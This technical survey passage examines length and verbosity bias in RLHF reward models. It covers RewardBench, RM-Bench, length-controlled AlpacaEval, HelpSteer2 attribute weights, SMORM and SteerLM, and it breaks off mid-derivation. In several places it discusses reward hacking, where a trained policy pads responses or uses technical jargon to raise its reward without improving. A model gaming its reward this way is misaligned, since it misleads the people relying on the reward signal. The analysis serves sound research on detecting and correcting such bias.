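*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) provides pairs with more reliable labels. Each of its 2,985 prompts comes with one response that people verified as better and one that was worse. The four prompt categories are Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The original overall score also included older preference test sets, at half the weight of a category.

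The Chat category has 358 pairs, and in most of them a strong language model wrote the better response and a weaker one wrote the worse. One subset compares GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model. The two models differ in style as well as in quality, so a reward model can do well by recognizing the style of strong models. In the 2024 results, 18 of the 20 leading open reward models also scored above 90% on Chat, which leaves little room to detect a loss of helpfulness signal.

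Chat Hard has 456 pairs and is more useful for testing length bias. All but 37 of them come from LLMBar, a dataset built to test language models as judges. Many of its rejected responses look good but answer a slightly different prompt. A reward model that rewards surface polish will do badly on these pairs. But the category doesn't vary length systematically, so a low score could have causes other than length bias.

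RewardBench also became less useful for choosing among the best reward models. In late 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that higher RewardBench scores among these models correlated with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the pairs with sets of four responses. For most prompts only one of the four is correct, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties.

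None of these domains tests length directly. The ties domain is the closest. It covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and part of its score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A strong preference for length could widen that spread, but only if the correct answers differ in length. A high overall score does not prove that length has no effect. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the results that Malik and colleagues published, and it is one of the models that Fein's team found to overcorrect against long responses.

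Researchers still use both versions. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on each but leaves out the ties domain because it doesn't suit a test where a judge picks one best response.

### RM-Bench's style variants

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) deliberately varies response length. It contains 1,327 prompts, and GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, both correct and incorrect. An uncensored model wrote the harmful responses. Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

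In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version with one wrong word. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct sentence.

Comparing three correct with three incorrect responses gives nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy covers the three in which both responses have the same style. Easy accuracy covers the three in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, and Hard accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect one does. A model that always scored the more elaborate response higher would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. Removing length bias should therefore raise Hard accuracy and lower Easy accuracy. A fall in Normal accuracy would suggest that the correction has also removed some of the helpfulness signal.

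But hard accuracy doesn't isolate length. Only one of its three comparisons, concise against detailed plain text, changes length without adding Markdown. The difference in length also varies a lot by subject. Correct chat responses average 40 tokens in the concise style and 351 in detailed plain text, while correct code responses average 503 and 628. Length varies most in chat, which has only 129 prompts.

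The concise responses are also summaries of the detailed ones, so they lose content along with words. A judge who prefers a detailed chat response with one error to a correct 40-token summary might be valuing completeness. In that case, Hard accuracy counts some legitimate preferences as style bias.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts how well a policy performs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with results on maths, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The comparison involved only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026).

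### Separating filler from content

To tell a preference for length from a preference for completeness, a test needs pairs in which the extra text is useless and pairs in which it is useful. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built a small set of each. For each of the 50 expansion pairs, a language model expanded a response from about 64 words to about 178, with instructions to elaborate without adding new facts. Each of the 25 truncation pairs contains a full answer of about 485 words and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length.

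For the expansion pairs, the bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one, with ties allowed. Judges that reward only length and judges that reward content should both prefer the full answers in the truncation pairs, but the bias score should be positive for those that reward only length and zero or below for those that reward content.

Soumik tested five language models as judges but no reward models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B favored the padded responses, with bias scores of 0.40, 0.24 and 0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter versions at −0.12. All five preferred the full answer in at least 88% of truncation pairs.

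The same design could test a reward model before and after decorrelation. A successful correction would remove the preference for padding and leave the preference for full answers intact. The truncation pairs would be a demanding test because their responses differ by about 300 words, compared with about 114 in the expansion pairs, so a per-word penalty would affect them much more.

In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, but the longer response isn't a padded version of the shorter one. There are also too few pairs for scores near zero to show which way a judge leans.

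### Measuring the trained policy

A reward model can pass all these tests and still lead a policy to write long responses, so researchers also evaluate the policy. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions and compares its responses with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's response, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate.

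Dubois and colleagues correct the win rate for length with a logistic regression. For a tested model $m$, the baseline 0 and an instruction $x$, they predict the judge's preference as

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_0 + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_0}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_0)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_0$ are the lengths of the two responses and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference. The $\theta$ terms stand for overall quality, $\phi_m$ for the effect of length, and $\gamma_x$ for the difficulty of the instruction, which the $\psi$ terms allow to affect each model differently. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less once the difference is large. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions. The result is an estimate of the win rate if both models' responses had the same length.

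The correction makes the win rate harder to manipulate. When the researchers told one model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of responses, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence that this was a real improvement is modest (p = 0.07), and the site's voters may have length biases too.

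Like simple subtraction, this method removes the whole effect of length, including any that comes from useful content. It also works poorly when a model's responses are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, because the tanh term is then almost constant and the data can't separate the effect of length from overall quality. Developers can still game the measure to some extent. Cutting most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters gave an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, which lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

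*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* proposes AdapAlpaca, which avoids the regression by comparing each response with a reference response of similar length.

*ODIN* instead compares methods across a range of lengths. It trains many policies with different settings for each method, then plots each policy's score from a GPT-4 judge against its average response length. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy beats on score without writing longer responses. One method is better than another if its front is higher at the same length, so nobody has to decide in advance how much of the length effect is legitimate.

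This requires many training runs, and a method with more runs has more chances to produce a good policy. In the *ODIN* experiments, the baselines had the larger search, which put the paper's own method at a disadvantage. Two policies can also have the same average length even if one writes long responses only where they help and the other pads every response a little. Both appear at the same length on the plot, and only the judge's score can distinguish them.

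## Reward models that predict each attribute separately

To subtract verbosity from a reward, a developer needs a model that estimates verbosity. NVIDIA trained two such models on HelpSteer2 in 2024, one built on Meta's Llama 3 70B and one on its own Nemotron-4 340B. Each model predicts all five attribute ratings, and the developer combines the predictions into a single reward. NVIDIA's researchers claimed that learning to predict verbosity helps a model distinguish it from quality. If so, the helpfulness score would be less biased even without subtracting verbosity.

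### Five scores from one hidden state

The HelpSteer2 models are regression reward models with five heads, one per attribute. The heads form a single linear layer on the hidden state of the end-of-response token. Wang and colleagues trained both models for two passes through the data, minimizing the squared error against the annotators' averaged ratings, and evaluated the checkpoints with the lowest error on held-out ratings.

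The predictions usually fall between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the rating scale. For any prompt, a predicted verbosity of 3 means the response is fairly long for that prompt. Bradley-Terry scores don't have a fixed meaning across prompts, because each prompt can have its own offset.

The released models output nine numbers, but the first four are untrained leftovers from an older format. NVIDIA's annotation script rounds the predictions to whole numbers because it was written for labeling training data. The model card for NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM* recommends using the unrounded values to rank responses. Rounding would put two responses with predicted verbosity of 1.4 and 1.6 a full point apart.

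The Llama model scored 88.8% on RewardBench and the Nemotron model 92.0%, the best result on the leaderboard in June 2024. The quality of the ratings and responses in the training data evidently mattered much more than having verbosity ratings. When Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama base model on the first HelpSteer dataset, which has the same five attributes, it scored only 66.1%, compared with 79.1% when they trained it on Open Assistant, which has no verbosity ratings.

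### From five scores to one

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning need a single number, so NVIDIA recommends multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. The weights come from the model cards for the Llama model and for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*:

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.4 |
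| Nemotron-4 340B | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |

The June 2024 version of the HelpSteer2 paper prints the Nemotron model's helpfulness weight as "0, 3", apparently a misprint for 0.3.

Suppose someone asks why bread rises. A concise response says that yeast gives off gas but doesn't explain why the dough holds it in. A padded response gives the same incomplete explanation and adds remarks about home baking. Both score 2 for helpfulness, 2 for correctness and 4 for coherence, but the concise response scores 1 for verbosity and the padded one scores 3. A third response is padded in the same way but uses more technical words, which raises its complexity score from 1 to 2.

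| Response | Complexity | Verbosity | Llama total | Nemotron total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 1 | 1 | 4.85 | 4.06 |
| Padded | 1 | 3 | 4.05 | 3.40 |
| Padded, more technical | 2 | 3 | 4.60 | 3.87 |

Padding lowers the reward by 0.8 points with the Llama weights and 0.66 with the Nemotron weights. To offset this through helpfulness alone, the padded response's helpfulness score would have to rise by 1.23 points with the Llama weights and 2.2 with the Nemotron weights. The 2.2-point increase would take the score past the top of the scale.

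These figures overstate the penalty, because a more helpful response is usually more correct too. Going by the correlations and standard deviations in HelpSteer2, each extra point of helpfulness comes with about 0.94 points of correctness and 0.25 of coherence. With those gains included, a response needs about 0.5 extra points of helpfulness to offset the padding with the Llama weights, and about 0.6 with the Nemotron weights.

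The positive weight on complexity counteracts the verbosity penalty. In the example, one extra point of complexity restores 0.55 of the 0.8 points lost, or 0.47 of the 0.66. If complexity rises by more than about 0.7 points for each point of verbosity, padding raises the total, so a policy could escape the penalty by padding in technical language. The complexity weight also favors expert vocabulary when a user would prefer plain words.

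How much the two terms cancel in practice depends on the correlation between complexity and verbosity. If that correlation were 0.5, each extra point of verbosity would come with about 0.46 points of complexity, given the spread of the ratings. The complexity term would then offset almost two thirds of the verbosity penalty.

### What the negative weight corrects

NVIDIA arrived at −0.4 by searching for the weights that gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench, not by trying to bring the correlation with verbosity to zero. It reported its results on the same benchmark, so the reported accuracies are somewhat inflated.

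A rough calculation gives the verbosity weight that would leave the Llama total uncorrelated with verbosity. In HelpSteer2, an extra point of verbosity goes with about 0.10 points of helpfulness, which adds 0.065 to the total. If correctness rises at the same rate, it adds another 0.08. Subtracting about 0.15 per point of verbosity would cancel both, so NVIDIA's weight of −0.4 looks far too strong if only these two attributes rise with verbosity. If complexity also has a correlation of 0.5 with verbosity, it adds another 0.25 and brings the required subtraction to 0.40, almost exactly NVIDIA's figure. Whether the total is roughly neutral to verbosity or clearly penalizes it therefore depends on how strongly complexity correlates with verbosity.

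The search also can't show why a negative weight helped. The verbosity term may have removed a length bonus from the helpfulness and correctness scores. Or, among RewardBench responses with similar predicted quality, the rejected ones may be wordier than the preferred ones, in which case a verbosity penalty would raise accuracy even if the scores were unbiased.

NVIDIA's own training runs did without the penalty. For both DPO and PPO, the June 2024 paper defines a "goodness score" as

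$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

These are the first three Llama weights, with complexity and verbosity left out. Wang and colleagues write that this formula best separated preferred from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts, although their search on the same benchmark also produced the five-weight formula. In the DPO runs, they used the goodness score to pick the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt. In the PPO run, they used it as the reward after rescaling it by its mean and standard deviation on HelpSteer2 responses.

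This reward gives the concise and padded explanations of rising bread the same score. A policy gains from length only if padding raises the three remaining scores. Padding can't have raised them much, since the PPO policy's responses averaged 1,497 characters, slightly fewer than the 1,514 of the model it started from. This is modest evidence that the three scores had little length bias, but it doesn't show whether the verbosity ratings contributed to that.

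### Does predicting verbosity purify the other scores?

Wang and colleagues argue in the HelpSteer2 paper that a reward model trained on binary preferences may treat length as quality, because longer responses tend to be more helpful. They say a model that also has to predict verbosity ratings can separate the two.

Nothing in the loss itself forces this separation. For fixed hidden states $h$, the weights that minimize the squared error for attribute $j$ are

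$$w_j = \mathbb{E}\big[h h^{\top}\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[h\, s_j\big]$$

where $s_j$ is the rating for that attribute. The helpfulness weights depend on the helpfulness ratings and on no others. If annotators gave long responses too much credit, the best helpfulness head reproduces that mistake, whether or not there is a verbosity head next to it.

Verbosity ratings can still influence the helpfulness score because training also adjusts the base model, which changes the hidden states. This can help if the model starts out with a feature that mixes length and quality. Errors in the verbosity predictions then push training toward two separate features, and the helpfulness head can rely on the one for quality. But training on verbosity could also make it easier for the helpfulness head to read length from the hidden states and use it. With limited data, the five predictions might also compete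 for the same features. An experiment is needed to determine which effect is larger.

The comparisons in the HelpSteer2 paper don't isolate the effect of the verbosity ratings, because they change the dataset along with the type of label. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, from later in 2024, comes closer. Wang and colleagues trained one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone, using the same responses and starting both from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

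| RewardBench category | Five attributes | Helpfulness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0 | 97.2 |
| Chat Hard | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Reasoning | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Overall | 92.4 | 93.0 |

The five-attribute model scored 92.4% overall on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0% of a model trained on helpfulness alone, even though the scoring method gave it a large advantage. The researchers tried every combination of attribute weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million in all, and kept the one with the best RewardBench result. One of those combinations gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and the other attributes a weight of 0, so the model's helpfulness head can't have scored above 92.4% by itself. By this measure, training on the other attributes didn't improve the helpfulness head's score.

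Chat Hard is the exception, and also the category where surface polish misleads reward models most. The five-attribute model leads by 1.3 points on Chat Hard, or about six of 456 pairs, and trails on Chat by about eight of 358. A verbosity penalty could produce both differences by lowering the scores of some good but long responses in Chat and some polished but wrong ones in Chat Hard. Chance could also produce them, since only one result is reported per model. Some of the Chat Hard labels come from GPT-4 instead of people, which makes a small lead harder to interpret.

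This is an indirect test of NVIDIA's claim, because the experiment adds four attributes at once and RewardBench doesn't vary length systematically. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they predict verbosity, then compare their helpfulness heads on padded and unpadded versions of the same responses. An effect would be hard to detect with HelpSteer2, though. Its helpfulness ratings have a correlation of only about 0.08 with length, so a model trained on them has little length bias to remove.

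### Regression and Bradley-Terry on the same responses

For the Bradley-Terry models, Wang and colleagues used the annotators' choices between the same responses. Each choice came with a strength $m$ of 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, the three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss are

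$$-\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The plain loss does not use $m$. The margin version trains the model toward a wider score gap when the preference is stronger, and the scaled version gives stronger preferences more weight. Suppose annotators found one response much better than another and the model scores it 1 point higher. The order is already right, but the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the scaled loss. Wang and colleagues suspect that such large losses can push a model away from correct predictions.

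| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 |

Plain Bradley-Terry training trails helpfulness regression by about four points on Chat Hard. This gap may not reflect reliance on surface features, because the scaled loss closes most of it without any attribute ratings, as it does for overall accuracy. The regression models also had more training data, with about 20,000 responses. Bradley-Terry training had 6,766 pairs, or about 13,500 responses, after the researchers dropped pairs with no clear winner and pairs on which annotators disagreed widely.

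To make the best model, the researchers combined the two kinds of training, then multiplied the change in the model's weights from the second, Bradley-Terry stage by 1.52. This last step raised accuracy from 93.7% to 94.1%.

The second stage's gain over regression alone (93.0%) seems to come from new information in the choices, since training that stage on pairs made from the helpfulness ratings gave 92.9%. Reversing the order, with Bradley-Terry first and regression second, gave 92.2%, possibly because a regression head does badly when it starts from scores far outside the range of 0 to 4. A few dozen training prompts shared wording with RewardBench prompts, and removing them lowered the 93.7% result only to 93.3%.

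### Length in the annotators' choices

Annotators had to penalize unnecessary verbosity in these choices, but only as part of clarity, which ranked last, after instruction-following, correctness and formatting. In the guidelines' worked examples, extra content counts in a response's favor when it is useful. For instance, a longer account of photosynthesis is rated slightly better than a shorter one, partly because it contains more facts.

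The annotators also explained each choice in writing, so the researchers could check how often length came up. They counted a justification as mentioning verbosity if it contained a word such as "concise", "shorter", "detailed" or "thorough", and 4.0% did. The figure was 12.9% for correctness and 3.5% for coherence. Keyword counts miss many mentions, so the researchers also used a language model to classify the justifications. It classified 23.6% as discussing verbosity, 61.4% correctness and 77.5% helpfulness.

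Both counts show that annotators often thought about length, but neither separates praise for brevity from praise for detail, so a reward model trained on the choices could have learned to favor long or short responses. The combined model's effect on a policy gives a hint about which it favored. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct against it with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, the average response grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. They regard the added text as meaningful because the policy also did well on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. With PPO, responses averaged 1,843 characters for the combined model and 1,506 for the older five-attribute Llama model, though the two runs differed in more than the type of reward.

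The released version, NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, outputs a single number, so a developer who dislikes this growth has no verbosity score to subtract. The number can be compared only between responses to the same prompt. On RewardBench, it ranged from about −33.5 to 2.7. The two-stage recipe improved accuracy slightly but eliminated the separate attribute scores and the rating scale.

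### Training both kinds of head at once

A model can keep both kinds of output if it trains them together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attach a Bradley-Terry head and a set of attribute heads to the same hidden state. Their method, SMORM, minimizes the sum of the two losses:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_S}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^{\top}(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_M}\Big[\big\lVert W_M^{\top} h(x,y) - s\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

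Here $\mathcal{D}_S$ is a set of preference pairs and $w_S$ are the weights of the preference head. $\mathcal{D}_M$ is a set of responses with attribute ratings $s$, and $W_M$ are the weights of the attribute heads. The two datasets don't have to share any prompts or responses, which is useful because preference pairs are plentiful and careful attribute ratings are scarce.

After training, a developer can score responses in three ways. SMORM-F uses only the preference head, SMORM-L takes the plain average of the attribute scores, and SMORM-M averages the preference score with the attribute scores.

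The plain average is an odd choice when verbosity is one of the attributes, because it rewards verbosity as much as helpfulness. NVIDIA's weights penalize verbosity. Suppose one response gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 1 for complexity and verbosity. Another gets 2 for helpfulness, correctness and complexity, and 4 for coherence and verbosity. Both average 2.8, but NVIDIA's Llama weights would give the first 7.75 and the second 4.20.

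### The theory behind joint training

Zhang's team offers two theorems for why the heads should help each other. The first bounds the average attribute score $\bar r_M$ from below by the preference score $r_S$:

$$\bar r_M(x,y) \ge c\, r_S(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

By this argument, a policy can't reach a very high preference score while its attribute scores stay low. The preference head alone should therefore give some protection against reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without improving.

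The paper's main condition is that, on average across pairs, the preferred response's predicted ratings, summed over all attributes, must be at least as high as the rejected response's. The constant $c$ is roughly the average difference between these sums, divided by the number of attributes and then by the average gap in preference scores.

The condition is reasonable, but it doesn't protect against length bias. Verbosity is one of the attributes in the sum, so the condition is easier to meet if preferred responses tend to be longer. A policy could also satisfy the bound by increasing verbosity without changing helpfulness.

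The bound is also informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the differences between responses. The theorem assumes that hidden states have a limited size, and under that assumption any two linear scores satisfy an inequality of this form if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. The paper correctly concludes that a higher preference score implies a higher lower bound on the attribute average, but the average itself can still be lower.

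The second theorem states that, with enough data, joint training gives both heads a smaller expected squared error than separate training. Both datasets provide information about the same base model, so the estimates of its parameters have less random error. A lemma then shows that small errors in the scores can cause only small errors in the predicted probability of a preference, because the slope of the logistic function is never more than one quarter.

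This argument holds only if one set of base-model parameters is ideal for both tasks. If the people who chose between responses wanted something different from the people who rated attributes, training on the second dataset could move the parameters in the wrong direction. Joint training can also reduce random error without reducing bias. If the preference labels favor length, the head's ideal score includes that bias, and joint training brings the head's output closer to that score.

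### Results on unfamiliar prompts

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Zhang and colleagues tested how a policy behaves on prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on. They trained reward models from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on Skywork's collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. They trained the attribute heads only on HelpSteer2 samples that were also in the Skywork collection, which added new ratings but no new responses.

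The policy's prompts came from a different collection, Unified-Feedback, with 20,000 for PPO training and 1,000 held out for evaluation. For best-of-n, the researchers increased n from 1 to 405. The selected responses then differ from the policy's ordinary ones by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 5 at n = 405. A larger "gold" reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, stood in for human judgment. Reward hacking would appear as a gold score that stops rising, or falls, while the trained reward keeps going up.

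ODIN, which trains one head for quality and one for length, did modestly well in best-of-n, but its gold score fell during PPO. GRM's gold score rose during PPO but fell in best-of-n. GRM trains the reward model with a text-generation loss alongside the preference loss. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the ODIN result that correcting for length alone isn't enough to stop reward hacking.

They also trained a preference model and an attribute model separately and combined their scores. The combination did better than ODIN and GRM, but in best-of-n it did worse than the plain Bradley-Terry model, apparently because the attribute model was weak. Joint training gave the best gold scores in both settings. The jointly trained model's preference head alone performed about as well as the average of all its heads.

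That last result is relevant to NVIDIA's claim because SMORM-F never uses an attribute score when it rates a response. Any benefit from the attribute ratings must have reached the preference head through the shared hidden state. Verbosity ratings could make a helpfulness score less dependent on verbosity in the same way. So attribute ratings can improve another head, at least for a 2-billion-parameter model.

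The experiment adds all five attributes together, so it doesn't show whether the verbosity ratings contributed. The gold model also learned from preference data and may favor long responses too. The gold score could therefore rise while responses keep getting longer, and a method such as ODIN that keeps responses shorter could score lower as a result.

The results were similar with Mistral 7B as the base for the reward models. On unfamiliar prompts, neither the plain Bradley-Terry model nor GRM showed clear signs of reward hacking this time, but joint training still led to a higher gold score. When the reward model's training pairs and the policy's prompts both came from Unified-Feedback, the gold score during PPO rose slowly and then fell with the plain model, but kept rising with the jointly trained one. Zhang and colleagues published the work at ICLR in 2026.

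### Joint training on ranking tests

Joint training also improved ranking accuracy. With 40,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, the HelpSteer2 ratings and Gemma 2B as the base, the preference head's RewardBench score rose from 64.2% to 71.0%. On Chat Hard it rose from 37.5% to 44.1%, but both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing.

The attribute heads gained more. For Mistral 7B on the same data, the average of their scores rose from 66.0% to 79.9% on RewardBench and from 52.0% to 64.4% on RM-Bench, the benchmark that varies the style of responses. Nearly all of the RewardBench gain came from Chat (71.8% to 94.4%) and Safety (54.3% to 83.6%), while Chat Hard rose only from 60.1% to 61.8%. With the larger preference set and attribute ratings from UltraFeedback, Chat Hard fell from 65.1% to 61.0%.

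Zhang and colleagues also replaced the plain average with a gating network, a small network that reads the prompt and sets the weight of each attribute. With it, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0% on RewardBench, against 88.8% for NVIDIA's Llama 3 70B model, which used the same attribute data. The smaller model also learned from 40,000 extra preference pairs, but it had a tenth of the parameters. The paper lists the Nemotron model's average as 93.7%, but that is its Reasoning score, and its overall score is 92.0%.

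## Fine-tuning a model to follow a requested verbosity level

Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning makes verbosity an input to the policy. The policy reads the desired level together with the prompt, and learns from labeled examples what responses at each level look like. The same model can then serve one user who asks for a verbosity of 1 and another who asks for a 4. A developer who instead subtracts verbosity from the reward has to choose one penalty, and every user gets the resulting policy.

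Conditioning also differs in that it handles a length bonus without anyone having to estimate its size. Suppose again that the helpfulness labels follow $r = h + cv$, with an unwanted bonus of $c$ per point of verbosity. Among responses with the same $v$, $cv$ is constant, so a higher label can only come from higher $h$. Padding therefore doesn't help a policy meet a request for a high $r$ at a fixed $v$. Conditioning also keeps the part of helpfulness that rises with verbosity, because a developer can request whatever level suits the task. But someone has to choose that level, and the argument holds only if the verbosity labels are accurate and the training data contain enough good responses at the level requested.

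### The four steps of SteerLM

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents its method as a simpler alternative to RLHF. It needs no reinforcement learning, since every step trains a language model to predict the next token. The first version had no verbosity setting because it used ratings from Open Assistant, which did not cover verbosity.

In the first step, the researchers train an attribute prediction model. It reads a prompt and a response, then writes the ratings as text. They chose seven of Open Assistant's attributes, converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9, and joined the results into a string such as

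`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

In the second step, this model relabels the training data. It can label datasets without attribute ratings, such as the 348,600 conversations in HH-RLHF. Its predictions can also replace human ratings, which evens out differences between strict and lenient annotators.

The third step is attribute-conditioned fine-tuning itself. A fresh copy of the base model learns to produce each response $y$ from the prompt $x$ and the label string $a$, by minimizing

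$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid a, x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

This method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the label string added to the input. The labels matter most when the data contain poor responses. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate those responses along with the good ones, but when they are labeled as low quality, the model produces similar responses only if a user asks for low quality.

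The fourth step, bootstrapping, trains the model on its own samples. The researchers list every combination of ratings in the data that includes a quality of 9, pick combinations at random, and generate several responses to each prompt. The attribute prediction model then rates the responses, and the researchers fine-tune again using those ratings instead of the requested ones. For example, if a response was generated with a requested quality of 9 but is rated 5, it goes into the new training set as an example of a 5.

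### Results from 2023

Dong and colleagues tested the method on the Vicuna benchmark, which has 80 prompts, with GPT-4 scoring each response from 1 to 10. They set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes to 0. Their 43-billion-parameter model scored 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total, and a version built on Llama 2 13B scored 102.6%. An Open Assistant model trained with RLHF, based on LLaMA 30B, scored 94.2%. These models differ in their base models and training data, so we can't attribute the gap to conditioning alone. The scores also aren't corrected for length.

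Later that year, Wang and colleagues applied the method to HelpSteer and so added verbosity to the label string. They replaced the text-writing attribute predictor with a regression model, which worked better, and dropped bootstrapping because it gained them little. The labels now ran from 0 to 4, and the default request was for the maximum on everything except toxicity, humor and creativity. In the notation above, that is

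`quality:4,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:0,helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:4,verbosity:4`

According to NVIDIA's model card for the released version, *Llama2-70B-SteerLM-Chat*, users can set creativity, complexity and verbosity to any whole number from 0 to 4.

The main test was MT Bench, a set of 80 questions with one follow-up each. GPT-4 scores the responses from 1 to 10. All the models in the table start from Llama 2 70B, and length is the mean number of characters in their MT Bench responses.

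| Model | MT Bench | Length |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 7.54 | 1,193 |
| RLHF on HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 832 |
| DPO on Open Assistant | 6.98 | 835 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat (Meta's own version) | 6.86 | 1,351 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on Open Assistant | 6.29 | 604 |

SteerLM's responses were about twice as long as those from ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations, so a judge biased toward length could account for part of its lead. Twelve volunteers also ranked responses from three of the models, giving 240 rankings. They put SteerLM above Llama 2 Chat, the wordier of the other two, 57.5% of the time, and above the terser RLHF model 62.9% of the time. A simple preference for long or short responses would not produce both results, although the first margin is small for 240 rankings.

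When Wang and colleagues raised the verbosity setting, the mean response length rose from 422 to 1,125 characters. They did not measure helpfulness at each setting, so their results do not show how much useful content the short responses lost.

### Turning the reward model around

The training in SteerLM never checks whether the model's responses match the request. A model can learn a loose association between `verbosity:1` and short text, and nothing corrects it when it writes too much. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues proposed SteerLM 2.0, which uses the reward model to define the responses the policy should produce. Bayes' rule gives

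$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability that $y$ would get the requested ratings, and the second is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes $y$. A response is likely under this target if it is both likely to get those ratings and natural for the prompt.

The target has the same form as the optimal RLHF policy, with $\log P(a \mid x, y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$. This reward peaks at the requested verbosity, so it lowers the probability of responses that are too brief as well as those that are too long. A linear verbosity penalty, by contrast, always favors the shorter of two otherwise equal responses.

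The reward model predicts verbosity as a single number, such as 2.3, which Wang and colleagues convert into probabilities for the five possible ratings. They rescale the prediction to a value $r$ between 0 and 1 and use a Beta distribution with parameters $24r$ and $24(1-r)$. The total of 24 sets how tightly the distribution clusters around the prediction, and they chose it to match the spread of ratings in the training data. The probability of a rating is the share of the distribution that falls into its interval.

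If the five ratings split the range equally, a response with a predicted verbosity of 2 has a 67% chance of a rating of 2 and about a 16% chance each of a 1 and a 3. A response with a predicted verbosity of 3 has only a 5% chance of a 2. When the requested verbosity is 2, the first response therefore gets about twelve times the weight of the second, other things being equal.

Training the policy $Q_\theta$ toward the target requires samples. For each prompt, the original SteerLM model $Q'$ writes ten responses, and each gets two weights:

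$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}, \qquad b_i = \frac{Q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}$$

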